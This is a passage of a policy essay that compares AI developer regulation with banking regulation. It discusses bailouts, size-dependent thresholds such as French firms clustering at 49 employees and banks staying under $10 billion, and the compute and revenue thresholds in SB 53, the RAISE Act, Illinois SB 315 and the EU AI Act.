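Later evidence also counts against the idea that diversification explains the safety of concentrated systems. Beck, De Jonghe and Mulier (2022), in *Bank Sectoral Concentration and Risk*, used share prices to estimate which industries banks around the world were exposed to. Banks that specialised were less risky, both individually and for the system as a whole, possibly because they knew their borrowers better. However, banks that differed more from their competitors tended to be individually riskier, so a regulator that wanted more variety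 might have to accept some extra bank failures.

### How AI developers differ from banks

The diversification argument does not apply to AI. A bank with borrowers in many industries spreads its risk because they seldom all default in the same year. A developer that supplies one model to hospitals, law firms and schools concentrates its risk, because a flaw in the model can affect them all at once. Selling more products may keep a developer solvent after a bad year but does not make its model harder to steal.

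Banks are also unusually fragile. They let depositors withdraw their money on demand but lend it out for years, so a rumour can bring down even a sound bank, and a run like the one on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 can frighten depositors at other banks. AI developers have no depositors. Investors can stop funding a developer, but its rivals may then gain customers. Panic spreading between banks is part of the danger of having many weak ones, and it has no close equivalent among AI developers.

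Keeley's theory applies better. A developer that expects large profits for years has a reason not to risk them on an unsafe release, and more competition would make those profits smaller. But a bank already has its charter, while much of the profit AI developers hope for will go to whoever gets ahead. A larger prize can therefore make the developers chasing an established leader reckless, even if it makes the leader more cautious.

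The mechanism that Boyd and de Nicoló describe could have a counterpart in AI. If a few developers charged high prices, some customers would switch to free open-weight models, whose safeguards are easier to remove. That might raise the risk of misuse even if the leading developers were careful, though this argument is only a guess by analogy.

Banking crises mainly destroy money and jobs. A government can repay depositors and replace a bank's lost capital, so it may reasonably tolerate some failures in exchange for cheaper loans. It cannot compensate people for a pandemic in the same way.

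### Whether a government would rescue an AI developer

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI because the United States had at least five major frontier developers, and others would take the place of one that failed. This argument is more convincing for AI developers than for banks. A bankrupt developer's models would still work, and a court could sell them to a competitor.

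The promise would be harder to keep if a developer's failure hurt other companies. Data-centre owners have borrowed heavily, relying on long contracts with a few developers. If one of those developers could not pay, its suppliers and their lenders might be in trouble too. The damage could also spread through share prices. Angelopoulos (2025) studied 30 stock markets from 1998 to 2020 and found that systemic financial crises were more likely when a market was more concentrated. A government might therefore rescue an AI developer for financial reasons even if its models were easy to replace.

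A rescue of this kind would protect creditors from losses if a developer couldn't repay its debts. It would encourage developers to borrow cheaply and spend faster on computing power, but it would make a developer less careful about accidents only if its owners also expected to keep their shares or avoid paying victims.

For safety, it matters more whether a government would punish a developer that broke the rules. If hospitals, tax offices and the armed forces all relied on one company's models, switching off the models could do more immediate harm than leaving them on. Regulators might then hold back, as those overseeing Diversified Energy seem to have done because strict enforcement might have bankrupted the company. The developer could benefit from this even without a promise of leniency, as long as it knew that the government had no good alternative.

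The American government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 shows that the government has been willing to act against a leading developer. But the two suspended models were new, so few essential services could have come to depend on them. Suspending a model that a health service had used for three years would be a harder test of that willingness.

Having several developers makes enforcement easier if customers of a suspended developer can switch to another. Three developers might be enough if the other two have spare computing power and their models do not share the flaw that caused the suspension. Even thirty would help little if they had all built on the same base model.

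Governments could prepare for an AI developer's failure without changing the number of developers. After the 2008 crisis, American regulators began requiring the largest banks to write plans for how they could fail without a rescue. A similar plan for an AI developer could specify which models its most important customers would switch to and who would keep its own models' parameters secure if the company went bankrupt.

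## What happens when rules start at a certain size

The banking rules that America adopted after the 2008 crisis get stricter as a bank grows. Many other laws are more lenient with small firms, and workplace regulators skip routine inspections of sites with fewer than 11 workers. Economists can justify some of these exemptions, but the exemptions also give firms a reason to stay small or look small. They can move harmful work to the firms that regulators watch least.

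### The size at which a rule pays for itself

A rule can be worthwhile overall and still not be worth applying to a small firm. Every firm has to learn the rule, keep records and perhaps buy equipment, and much of this costs the same however much the firm sells. In *Does Size Matter* (2004), the law professor Bradford compares these costs with the harm a rule prevents.

Write F for the fixed cost of complying, a for the extra cost per customer and b for the harm prevented per customer. The rule costs more than it prevents at any firm with fewer customers than

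F/(b − a)

Suppose a safety rule costs each firm $200,000 a year plus $1 per customer, and prevents $5 of harm per customer. The harm prevented equals the cost when a firm has 200,000/(5 − 1), or 50,000, customers.

| Customers | Cost of the rule | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $210,000 | $50,000 | −$160,000 |
| 50,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| 500,000 | $700,000 | $2,500,000 | $1,800,000 |

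Exempting firms also costs money, because someone has to check which ones qualify. If checking costs $40,000 a year per exempt firm, the right threshold falls to 40,000 customers. If it costs more than $200,000, no firm should be exempt.

The threshold should also be lower if small firms do more harm per customer. With $21 of preventable harm per customer instead of $5, the rule would pay for itself at 10,000 customers. Bradford argues that the smallest firms should still be exempt, since a firm with almost no customers can do very little harm.

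That last step fails for some AI harms. If a security rule prevents $1 million of expected harm from the theft of a dangerous model, it is worth spending $200,000 on, even for a developer with no customers. An exemption could still make sense for models too weak to be worth stealing, but not for developers with low sales.

A government can also give small firms lighter duties instead of none, which economists call tiering. Bradford's example is a set of rules for disabled access that requires lifts, flashing alarms and Braille signs in large buildings but only the signs in very small ones. *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) found that if compliance costs large firms less relative to their size, tiering can sometimes make some people better off and nobody worse off.

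An exemption is not justified just because a rule would close small firms. Bradford imagines five small firms that would each pay 100 to comply with a rule and prevent 90 of harm by doing so. Complying separately would cost more than the harm it prevents. But if the firms merged, at a cost of 50, the combined firm could comply for 350 and prevent 450 of harm, so applying the rule would leave society 50 better off than exempting them.

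### Firms that shrink to escape a rule

So far the example treats each firm's size as fixed, but a firm just above a threshold can cut its output to get below it. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) shows that such cuts can be good or bad for society.

Suppose a regulated firm makes 100 units and causes 2 points of harm per unit, or 200 in total. If it shrinks to the exempt limit of 60 units and then causes 3 points per unit, its total harm falls to 180. If it causes 5 points per unit once exempt, its total harm rises to 300.

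Kaplow finds that high compliance costs do not always justify exempting more firms. If a firm is indifferent between complying and shrinking to qualify for the exemption, shrinking would save it as much in compliance costs as it would lose in profits from lower sales. When a slightly higher limit persuades that firm to shrink, the only net effect on society is the change in harm. Meanwhile, firms already at the old limit expand, and their extra output is unregulated. In Kaplow's model, the best exemption can be zero even if compliance is very expensive.

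The model holds prices constant, so it leaves out customers who move to another firm when theirs shrinks. Evidence from American air-quality rules suggests that these shifts matter. Since 1978 the government has decided each year whether each county's air meets national standards. In counties that fail, polluting plants must install specific equipment, and larger plants face stricter requirements and enforcement.

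Becker and Henderson, in *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries* (2000), found that a county's failure to meet air quality standards reduced the number of new plants in its polluting industries by 26% to 45%. The effect was largest in industries with large plants, and production shifted towards firms with a single plant, which faced lighter regulation. They concluded that these small new plants contributed to pollution, as did older large plants that benefited from exemptions for plants built before the rules.

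Many companies may have built in cleaner counties instead, so the fall of 26% to 45% does not measure how many moved to a smaller size. The shift towards single-plant firms is better evidence that exemptions attract harmful activity. The shift also fits the evidence that small factories spend less on pollution control per unit of output.

### French firms with 49 workers

When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council (a staff committee with a say in how the firm is run), create a health and safety committee and send the labour ministry detailed information about its workers. In tax records, far more firms have 49 employees than 50.

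The number of firms normally falls steadily as size increases. In France, it drops suddenly at 50 employees and stays below the earlier trend at larger sizes. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this pattern to estimate that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

The estimated cost to the French economy is 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The higher figure includes people who lose their jobs because the rules make workers more expensive and wages do not fall enough to compensate. Workers lose most, while small firms gain because they are exempt from the rules and can hire at lower wages. The estimate does not include the value of safer workplaces or of giving staff a say.

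However, much of the cluster at 49 may come from firms under-reporting their workforce. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted workers from payroll records, which are harder for employers to falsify, and the cluster disappeared. The share of firms that declared too few workers jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 workers were especially likely to leave out one, and firms with 51 to leave out two, a pattern that honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce.

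Employers risk little by under-reporting their size on this form, because the number does not affect their taxes. But it is often the only public figure for a firm's size, so a trade union looking for firms that ought to have a works council has to rely on it. The share of firms that have an active council or are trying to elect one rises from about 25% to 60% when the declared number passes 49.

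Garicano and colleagues say their estimates hold up with payroll data because the estimates depend mainly on the shortage of larger firms and much less on the cluster of firms at 49 employees. But *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) compared firms on either side of the line and found signs of only limited effects on growth or performance. The 3.4% figure is probably too high because it assumes that firms above the line obey the rules. If many don't, the rules cost less but also protect fewer workers.

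### Banks just under $10 billion

Bank examiners check a bank's accounts, so a bank that wants to stay below an asset threshold probably has to limit its real growth. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, America's main response to the financial crisis, a bank with more than $10 billion in assets is examined by a consumer protection agency and can charge debit-card fees only up to a cap, which is about half the average fee that banks charged before. Such a bank also had to run yearly stress tests until a 2018 law ended that requirement for banks of its size.

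Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016) examined banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets. The share of quarterly observations below $10 billion rose from 48% in the roughly five years before the law to 77% afterwards. Banks just below $10 billion became about half as likely to cross it and stay above it for a year (7% of cases, down from 15%). Nothing similar happened among slightly smaller or larger banks.

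Customers bear some of the cost of this caution. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* that banks just below the law's thresholds increased their lending more slowly and charged higher interest rates.

In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) estimated the cost of the rules from how many banks avoided crossing the law's size thresholds. Crossing $10 billion in assets cost the equivalent of a 0.41% tax on profits, and crossing the next threshold, at $50 billion, added 0.11%. A bank with $50 billion would pay about $4.2 million a year, enough to employ 52 compliance officers. Banks' own estimates were usually much higher, perhaps because they wanted lighter rules.

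This estimate may be too low for large banks. Liberty Street Economics cites research by Federal Reserve economists estimating that the card-fee cap alone costs banks above the threshold about $10 billion a year in total. A 0.52% tax would raise that much only if those banks earned about $1.9 trillion a year, many times their actual profits. Alvero and colleagues infer costs from banks near the thresholds, which may have less to lose.

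Banks also respond when a threshold moves. In 2019 the Federal Reserve replaced the $50 billion line with a series of higher ones. The Cleveland Fed (2026) found that there was then less clustering of banks below $50 billion and new clustering below $100 billion and $250 billion. This is good evidence that the rules cause the clustering, since any other cause would have to shift to the same new thresholds at the same time.

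The former Federal Reserve governor Jeremy Stein suggested that rules that discourage banks from growing could be useful if very large banks endanger the whole economy. This argument is much weaker for rules that start at $10 billion, because a bank of that size seldom threatens the financial system.

An exemption can even hurt the owners of the exempt firms. In 2006 the Federal Reserve raised the size at which banks had to file detailed quarterly reports from $150 million to $500 million, and about 1,300 banks stopped filing them. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti, 2019) compared 108 newly exempt banks with 100 slightly larger ones. The exempt banks' market value fell by 7% relative to the book value of their equity. During the financial crisis, they made their profits look better by setting aside less for bad loans. They also spent about 25% more on outside professionals, mainly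 to improve internal controls, so shareholders were apparently paying for work that supervisors had done before.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology start-ups and held their deposits. In 2015 its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked Congress to raise the $50 billion asset threshold for stricter regulation, arguing that banks like his did not endanger the financial system. The 2018 law that ended stress tests for banks just above $10 billion also raised this threshold to $250 billion. It let the Federal Reserve decide which of the stricter rules to keep for banks with more than $100 billion.

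The bank's assets then tripled, from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, as start-ups raised large amounts of money and deposited it. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

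About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, so most customers had good reason to withdraw their money. Two days after the bank failed, the government guaranteed every deposit to stop the panic from spreading. The bank had stayed below the $250 billion threshold for the strictest rules, but the government still treated its failure as a danger to the whole financial system.

That April, the Federal Reserve published its own review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers first, for failing to manage basic risks. It also found that supervisors had been slow to see how serious the problems were and to make the bank fix them. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks.

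Barr's review also blamed the rules that followed the 2018 law, along with pressure on supervisors to be less assertive. It estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and about 17% short in February 2023. Oversight also lagged behind the bank's growth. The bank moved to the Federal Reserve's team for large banks only in 2021, and the new requirements were phased in, so it would not have faced its first stress test under them until 2024.

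Defenders of the 2018 law have several good arguments that the old rules would not have saved the bank. The liquidity rule prepares a bank for 30 days of heavy withdrawals, but this bank would have lost about four-fifths of its deposits in two days. The main stress test in 2022 was based on a deep recession with low interest rates, so it would probably have missed the danger from rising rates. Most of the bank's losses, about $15 billion, were on bonds it planned to keep until they matured, and neither the old nor the new rules would have deducted those losses from its capital.

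Supervisors already had the power to act on the problems they had found. Michelle Bowman, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, criticised the review as a hurried account produced under one board member.

The old rules probably could not have stopped the run once it began. They might have made a run less likely, because the liquidity rule would have required the bank to hold more cash or safer deposits months earlier. But a supervisor who left 31 warnings open might have been slow to enforce a stricter rule.

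### How thresholds fail

Clustering below a threshold does the least damage when the threshold measures the harm itself. California's carbon market exempts firms with low emissions, and *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* found that firms cluster near the limit. A firm that cuts its emissions to qualify at least pollutes less, but hiding a fiftieth worker to stay under a staffing threshold makes nobody safer. Similarly, an AI developer that trained a slightly weaker model to avoid a rule might reduce the danger a little, but under-reporting its computing power would not.

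A firm can also stay small on paper by splitting up, as some oil shippers did when they put each tanker in a separate company. A regulator can deal with this by counting companies with the same owner as one, but outsourcing to independent firms is harder to deal with. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank, describes how financial technology companies work through partner banks with less than $10 billion in assets, which can still charge higher debit-card fees than larger banks can. Together, the partners could handle far more than $10 billion without any one bank exceeding the threshold.

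Fast growth is a different problem because the firm may not be trying to avoid the rules. Thresholds based on a yearly average, followed by a long period to comply, suit firms that grow slowly. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in two years, and AI developers can grow even faster. xAI, founded in 2023, was training one of the world's largest models by 2025. A government could require a firm to prepare when it plans to cross a threshold, rather than after it has crossed. This works better for AI than for banking in one respect, because a developer has to book computing power before a large training run, while a bank can't know how much its customers will deposit.

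A threshold that measures the wrong thing is the hardest failure to fix. Silicon Valley Bank was dangerous because so many of its depositors could leave at once, a risk that its total assets did not measure. Bradford recommends measuring whatever makes the rule more valuable, such as emissions for a pollution rule, or something closely related that is easier to observe. A law can also combine measures and exempt only firms that are small on all of them. This would cover an AI developer with few staff and a powerful model, but each extra measure makes the law more complicated and gives firms more to dispute.

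Even a well-chosen threshold can become outdated. Dodd-Frank's $10 billion threshold does not rise with inflation, and according to the International Center for Law & Economics, it now covers about 130 institutions, up from about 80 when the law passed. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that bank trade groups asked the Federal Reserve in June 2026 to raise its 2019 thresholds and adjust them automatically. Automatic adjustment is fairly simple for a dollar threshold, but it is unclear whether a training compute threshold should rise or fall over time, because developers keep using more computing power while also learning to build equally capable models with less.

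## Size thresholds in AI rules and the dispute over them

California, New York and Illinois have each passed an AI law with two size thresholds, one for the model and one for the company. The main duties apply only to developers that exceed both. The EU sets a lower threshold for the model and none for the company, so a start-up can have almost no duties in California but extensive ones in Europe.

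### The present rules

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. Its text, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of any company under the same control.

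New York and Illinois copied both thresholds. The table compares the three state laws with the EU's AI Act and the White House accord of September 2026.

| Rule | Models covered | Who has the main duties | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
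| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | Above 10^25, or chosen by the European Commission | Developers of any size | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| White House accord | The signatories' models | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | None (voluntary) | September 2026 |

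In California, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

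Frontier developers with less revenue have four main duties:

- They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions.
- They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be badly hurt.
- They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.
- They must not punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

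The first three have little force, because SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. A small developer that hid an incident would break the law but could not be fined under it. The protection for staff is stronger, because an employee can go to court to stop retaliation. New York and Illinois also fine only large developers for safety violations.

California's fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would risk at most $1 million for a violation there, or 0.01% of that revenue, while the EU could fine it $300 million.

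### How the revenue line moved

Earlier versions of SB 53 set the revenue line at $100 million. One version also required outside audits starting in 2030. A California State Assembly committee explained in its analysis that the delay would give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The Assembly rewrote the bill on 5 September 2025, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature. The version that became law had the $500 million line and no compulsory audits. A developer with $300 million in revenue would have had the main duties under the earlier line but now has only the basic ones.

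As first signed, New York's RAISE Act used a different test. It applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models, according to the legal news site JD Supra. It also covered some smaller models trained on a larger model's answers, if the computing power cost more than $5 million.

In March 2026 New York replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the state also cut the maximum fines by 90%. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The definitions in the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) no longer mention models that learn from another model's answers.

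This change mattered most for well-funded start-ups with little revenue. A developer that had spent $150 million on training and earned $20 million a year would have had the main duties under New York's first version, but does not under the amended one. The amended law is still stricter than California's in some ways. Frontier developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must pay the state's costs of running the law.

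Illinois went further by requiring yearly outside audits of frontier developers. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state with such a requirement, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes rules to keep auditors independent. An auditor and a developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor the unredacted versions of its published documents and publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own safety plan, so a developer with a weak plan could pass by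 following it.

### Europe's lower line

The EU's AI Act sets two thresholds for training compute. A model trained with more than about 10^23 operations that can generate language, images or video normally counts as a general-purpose model, and its developer has some documentation duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that developers typically use this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing a systemic risk.

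Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The same summer, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made compliance easier for more companies by extending several measures for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps", which have outgrown that category. The change is meant to smooth the move from one size class to the next, which is a sensible response to firms clustering below thresholds.

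As the Council of the European Union describes it, a small mid-cap has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. A developer with 300 staff, €20 million in sales and €2 billion in the bank could therefore qualify, because it only has to meet one of the financial limits. The relief mostly simplifies paperwork, and it doesn't exempt a small developer from the safety duties if its model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

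### An accord without a threshold

The White House accord applies only to the six companies that signed it. They promised oversight by their boards as well as the safety controls and audits. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government was considering giving the agreement legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms more critically, as an instruction to "police yourselves".

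A list of names avoids arguments about how to measure size, but it goes out of date when a new developer catches up. All six signatories are large or belong to a large company, so the accord doesn't cover small developers. If Congress turned the accord into law, it would have to decide who else to cover.

### Four developers under the same rules

The cost of a training run gives a rough idea of which developers can cross each compute threshold. Suppose an AI chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. At the same price, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^23 cost about $140,000. These figures exclude experiments, failed runs and salaries.

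The table applies the rules to four hypothetical developers, assuming that each offers its model in all the places listed.

| Developer | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory with $10 billion in revenue and a model at 3 × 10^26 | Main duties | Safety duties |
| A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a model at 2 × 10^26 | Basic duties, without fines | Safety duties |
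| A retailer with $50 billion in revenue that fine-tunes the laboratory's model, using 10^23 operations | Probably none | None as a developer |
| A foreign developer of an open-weight model at 6 × 10^24 | None | Duties for general-purpose models |

The start-up shows the effect of the revenue threshold most clearly. Its training run cost about $280 million, so it is small only in sales. A developer that sold nothing and used its model only for its own research would have even fewer duties. It would not have to publish the basic facts, because California requires them only when a developer makes a model available to others. It would not have to send summaries of internal risks to the state, because only large developers must do so. It would still have to report incidents, but it would not face a fine for failing to.

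Revenue thresholds also lag behind a company's growth. If the start-up earned $20 million in 2026, released a popular model in January 2027 and earned $3 billion that year, it would not become a large developer until January 2028. Illinois would not require it to hire an auditor until 90 days after that. The rules applied to Silicon Valley Bank similarly lagged behind its growth. Compute is a better early warning, because the state laws cover a frontier developer as soon as it starts training.

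Counting revenue across companies under the same control stops a large company from avoiding the main duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary. xAI, for example, has to count SpaceX's revenue as well as its own. But a large company that only finances or buys from an independent start-up does not control it, so the large company could get a frontier model from a developer with only the basic duties, much as Allied Chemical got its pesticide from Life Sciences Products.

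### When fine-tuning makes a firm a developer

The retailer's case is disputed. The policy analyst Neil Chilson argues in *More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, that companies that fine-tune someone else's model have no duties under the California law. A reader replied that the law counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. On that reading, the retailer's model would be just above 3 × 10^26 operations. Since the retailer also has $50 billion in revenue, it would need a catastrophic-risk plan for what might be a customer-service chatbot.

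Chilson's interpretation seems better, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used" or intends to use, and the retailer itself used only 10^23 operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) interprets New York's law as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models. There is some doubt about whether the law covers companies that retrain those models.

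The EU has a clearer test. A firm that modifies a model normally becomes the developer of a new one if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For the laboratory's model, a third is 10^26 operations, a thousand times what the retailer used. The Commission expected few firms to reach the threshold.

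This test is easy to apply if the original developer discloses its training compute, but many developers do not. It also measures the compute used to modify a model instead of how dangerous the modified model is. Someone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards with far less than a third of its training compute.

### Foreign open-weight developers

These laws can also apply to developers based abroad. The AI Act covers anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). New York's law covers frontier models that operate even partly in the state, which might include an open-weight model that someone else runs there.

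The foreign developer in the table avoids the main duties because training its model took too little compute, as would the developer of Kimi K2.5. At the assumed price, training Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $8 million. The Commission could still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but the American states have no similar power.

New York's first version came closer to covering such a model, because $8 million was above its $5 million threshold for models that learn from larger ones. But its duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total, so it also would not have covered a developer that trained just one cheap, capable model.

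### How many models and firms are covered

The three compute thresholds cover very different numbers of models. When the EU published its guidelines in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. At about the same time, Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25.

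In a 2025 forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning predicted that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. They gave each range a 90% chance of being right. They also estimated that a threshold covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would add only about 14 to 16 models a year.

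A threshold that rises as training runs grow would keep the regulator's workload steady, but it could stop covering models that are still dangerous. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon in 2027 can still do so in 2029, even if the largest training runs by then use ten times as much compute.

The number of companies with the main duties under American state laws is far smaller than the number of models. Chilson cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with more than $500 million in sales in 2024, but hardly any of them train models at 10^26 operations. Probably between five and ten companies exceed both thresholds. A better count should be available soon, because Illinois will require large frontier developers to register from January 2027 and will publish a list of those registered.

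There are probably almost no small frontier developers today, because few firms with little revenue can spend $140 million on one training run. That could change quickly. If the cost of computing fell by 30% a year, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $23 million after five years. The compute threshold would then exclude fewer start-ups, and how much oversight many of them received would depend on the revenue threshold.

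### Is a small developer's model safer?

Chilson's main objection to the revenue threshold is that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". If the legislature is worried about what a powerful model can do, he argues, the developer's revenue is irrelevant. He thinks the risks are small and that SB 53's costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size, so he is not asking for tougher rules on start-ups.

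California's legislators partly supported his objection in the findings they wrote into SB 53. They wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But the compute threshold already excludes those companies. The revenue threshold affects only companies that have trained a frontier-scale model, so the stated reason does not explain why the law includes that threshold.

Defenders of the revenue threshold argue more convincingly that expensive rules can protect large companies from competition. Chilson accepts this as a practical case for the exemption. On the rough estimate given earlier, oversight would cost a developer $4.8 million a year, about a quarter of the start-up's revenue but a tiny share of the laboratory's.

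Comparing the cost with revenue exaggerates the burden on this kind of start-up, though, because the same $4.8 million is only 3.4% of a $140 million training run. Investors who can pay for the run can probably pay for the safety work too, unless the rules also cause long delays or scare them away.

The benefit of the exemption depends on how much society gains from another developer at the frontier. A fourth or fifth strong competitor could expose the others' mistakes and give customers an alternative if a regulator suspended a model. In the race models, it could also push every developer to move faster. Neither possibility justifies exempting the newcomer from incident reports, which cost little and help everyone learn from accidents.

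California could keep the lighter duties for small developers and still enforce them. A modest fine for hiding an incident would do little to protect large companies from competition, since an honest start-up would never pay it. The state could reserve the expensive duties for developers with more money, or phase them in as a start-up's spending grows.

Chilson also objects that the $500 million threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just its revenue from AI. A bank or hospital group that trained a frontier model would have the main duties immediately, while a specialist start-up with an identical model would not. He admits this hardly matters in practice, because such companies will almost always license a model rather than train one. If one did train its own, the evidence on small sites owned by larger firms gives some reason to watch it closely.

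### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed basing rules on the company, for example on how much it spends on AI research and development, rather than on the compute used for any one model. Some important risks come from how a company works, such as how well it guards its models and how it uses them internally before release. A company-based rule could cover these risks without requiring officials to decide which models count.

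Unlike a revenue test, a spending test would cover the start-up, which has little revenue but spends hundreds of millions of dollars, and would leave out the retailer if it only fine-tuned models. A developer could not avoid the test by training several models just below the compute line. New York's first version took a similar approach, adding up a developer's spending on computing for all its frontier models.

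A spending test would miss a developer that built a dangerous model cheaply. For example, a company might train a model like Kimi K2.5 while spending only $30 million a year on research. This gap will become more serious if methods keep improving. Companies could also argue about which salaries and computers count as AI research, or move some of the work to a partner. A rule based on company spending therefore seems better for overseeing the leading laboratories than for finding every developer with a dangerous model.

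David Sacks, who advises President Trump, has the opposite worry, that the 10^25 threshold in a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would reach start-ups. The cost estimate supports his claim, because a well-funded start-up can afford a $14 million training run, and many more will be able to as prices fall. A company that small would also struggle to bear the costs of oversight.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt most of those start-ups, but it would also exempt GPT-5 if Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right. A 10^25 threshold with lighter duties for poorer companies would avoid both problems. Neither threshold would cover the best open-weight models from early 2026.

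A government could instead test what models can do. Testing would cover Kimi K2.5 and dangerous models from start-ups, whatever they cost to train. However, a developer can't know the result before training, and evaluators may miss abilities that users discover later. Compute is more useful for choosing which models to test first than for judging which are dangerous.

### California's yearly review

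California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might then need further legislation. Chilson reads this as a near-admission that the exemption for companies below the law's thresholds is provisional, and advises companies that rely on it to plan for its end.

The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The department must consider federal and international thresholds, whether developers can tell before training if the rules will apply, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

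Outsiders can't easily check either of the current measures. Private companies do not have to publish their revenue, and outside estimates of training compute can be far off. Cloud companies could confirm how much computing power a customer rented, but not how much of it went into one model. Illinois's register will help identify companies that declare themselves large, but companies can under-report their size, as the French firms did with their staff numbers.

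Under the review's instructions, the definition of a large frontier developer should cover "well-resourced" developers, which need not mean those with high revenue. A start-up with $2 billion from investors is well resourced in any ordinary sense. The department could therefore recommend a different company test that counts money raised or spent on computing, as New York did at first, without departing from the law's purpose.

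In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues write that early choices, including which companies to cover, will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, by having companies disclose how they manage risks and giving the government ways to check.

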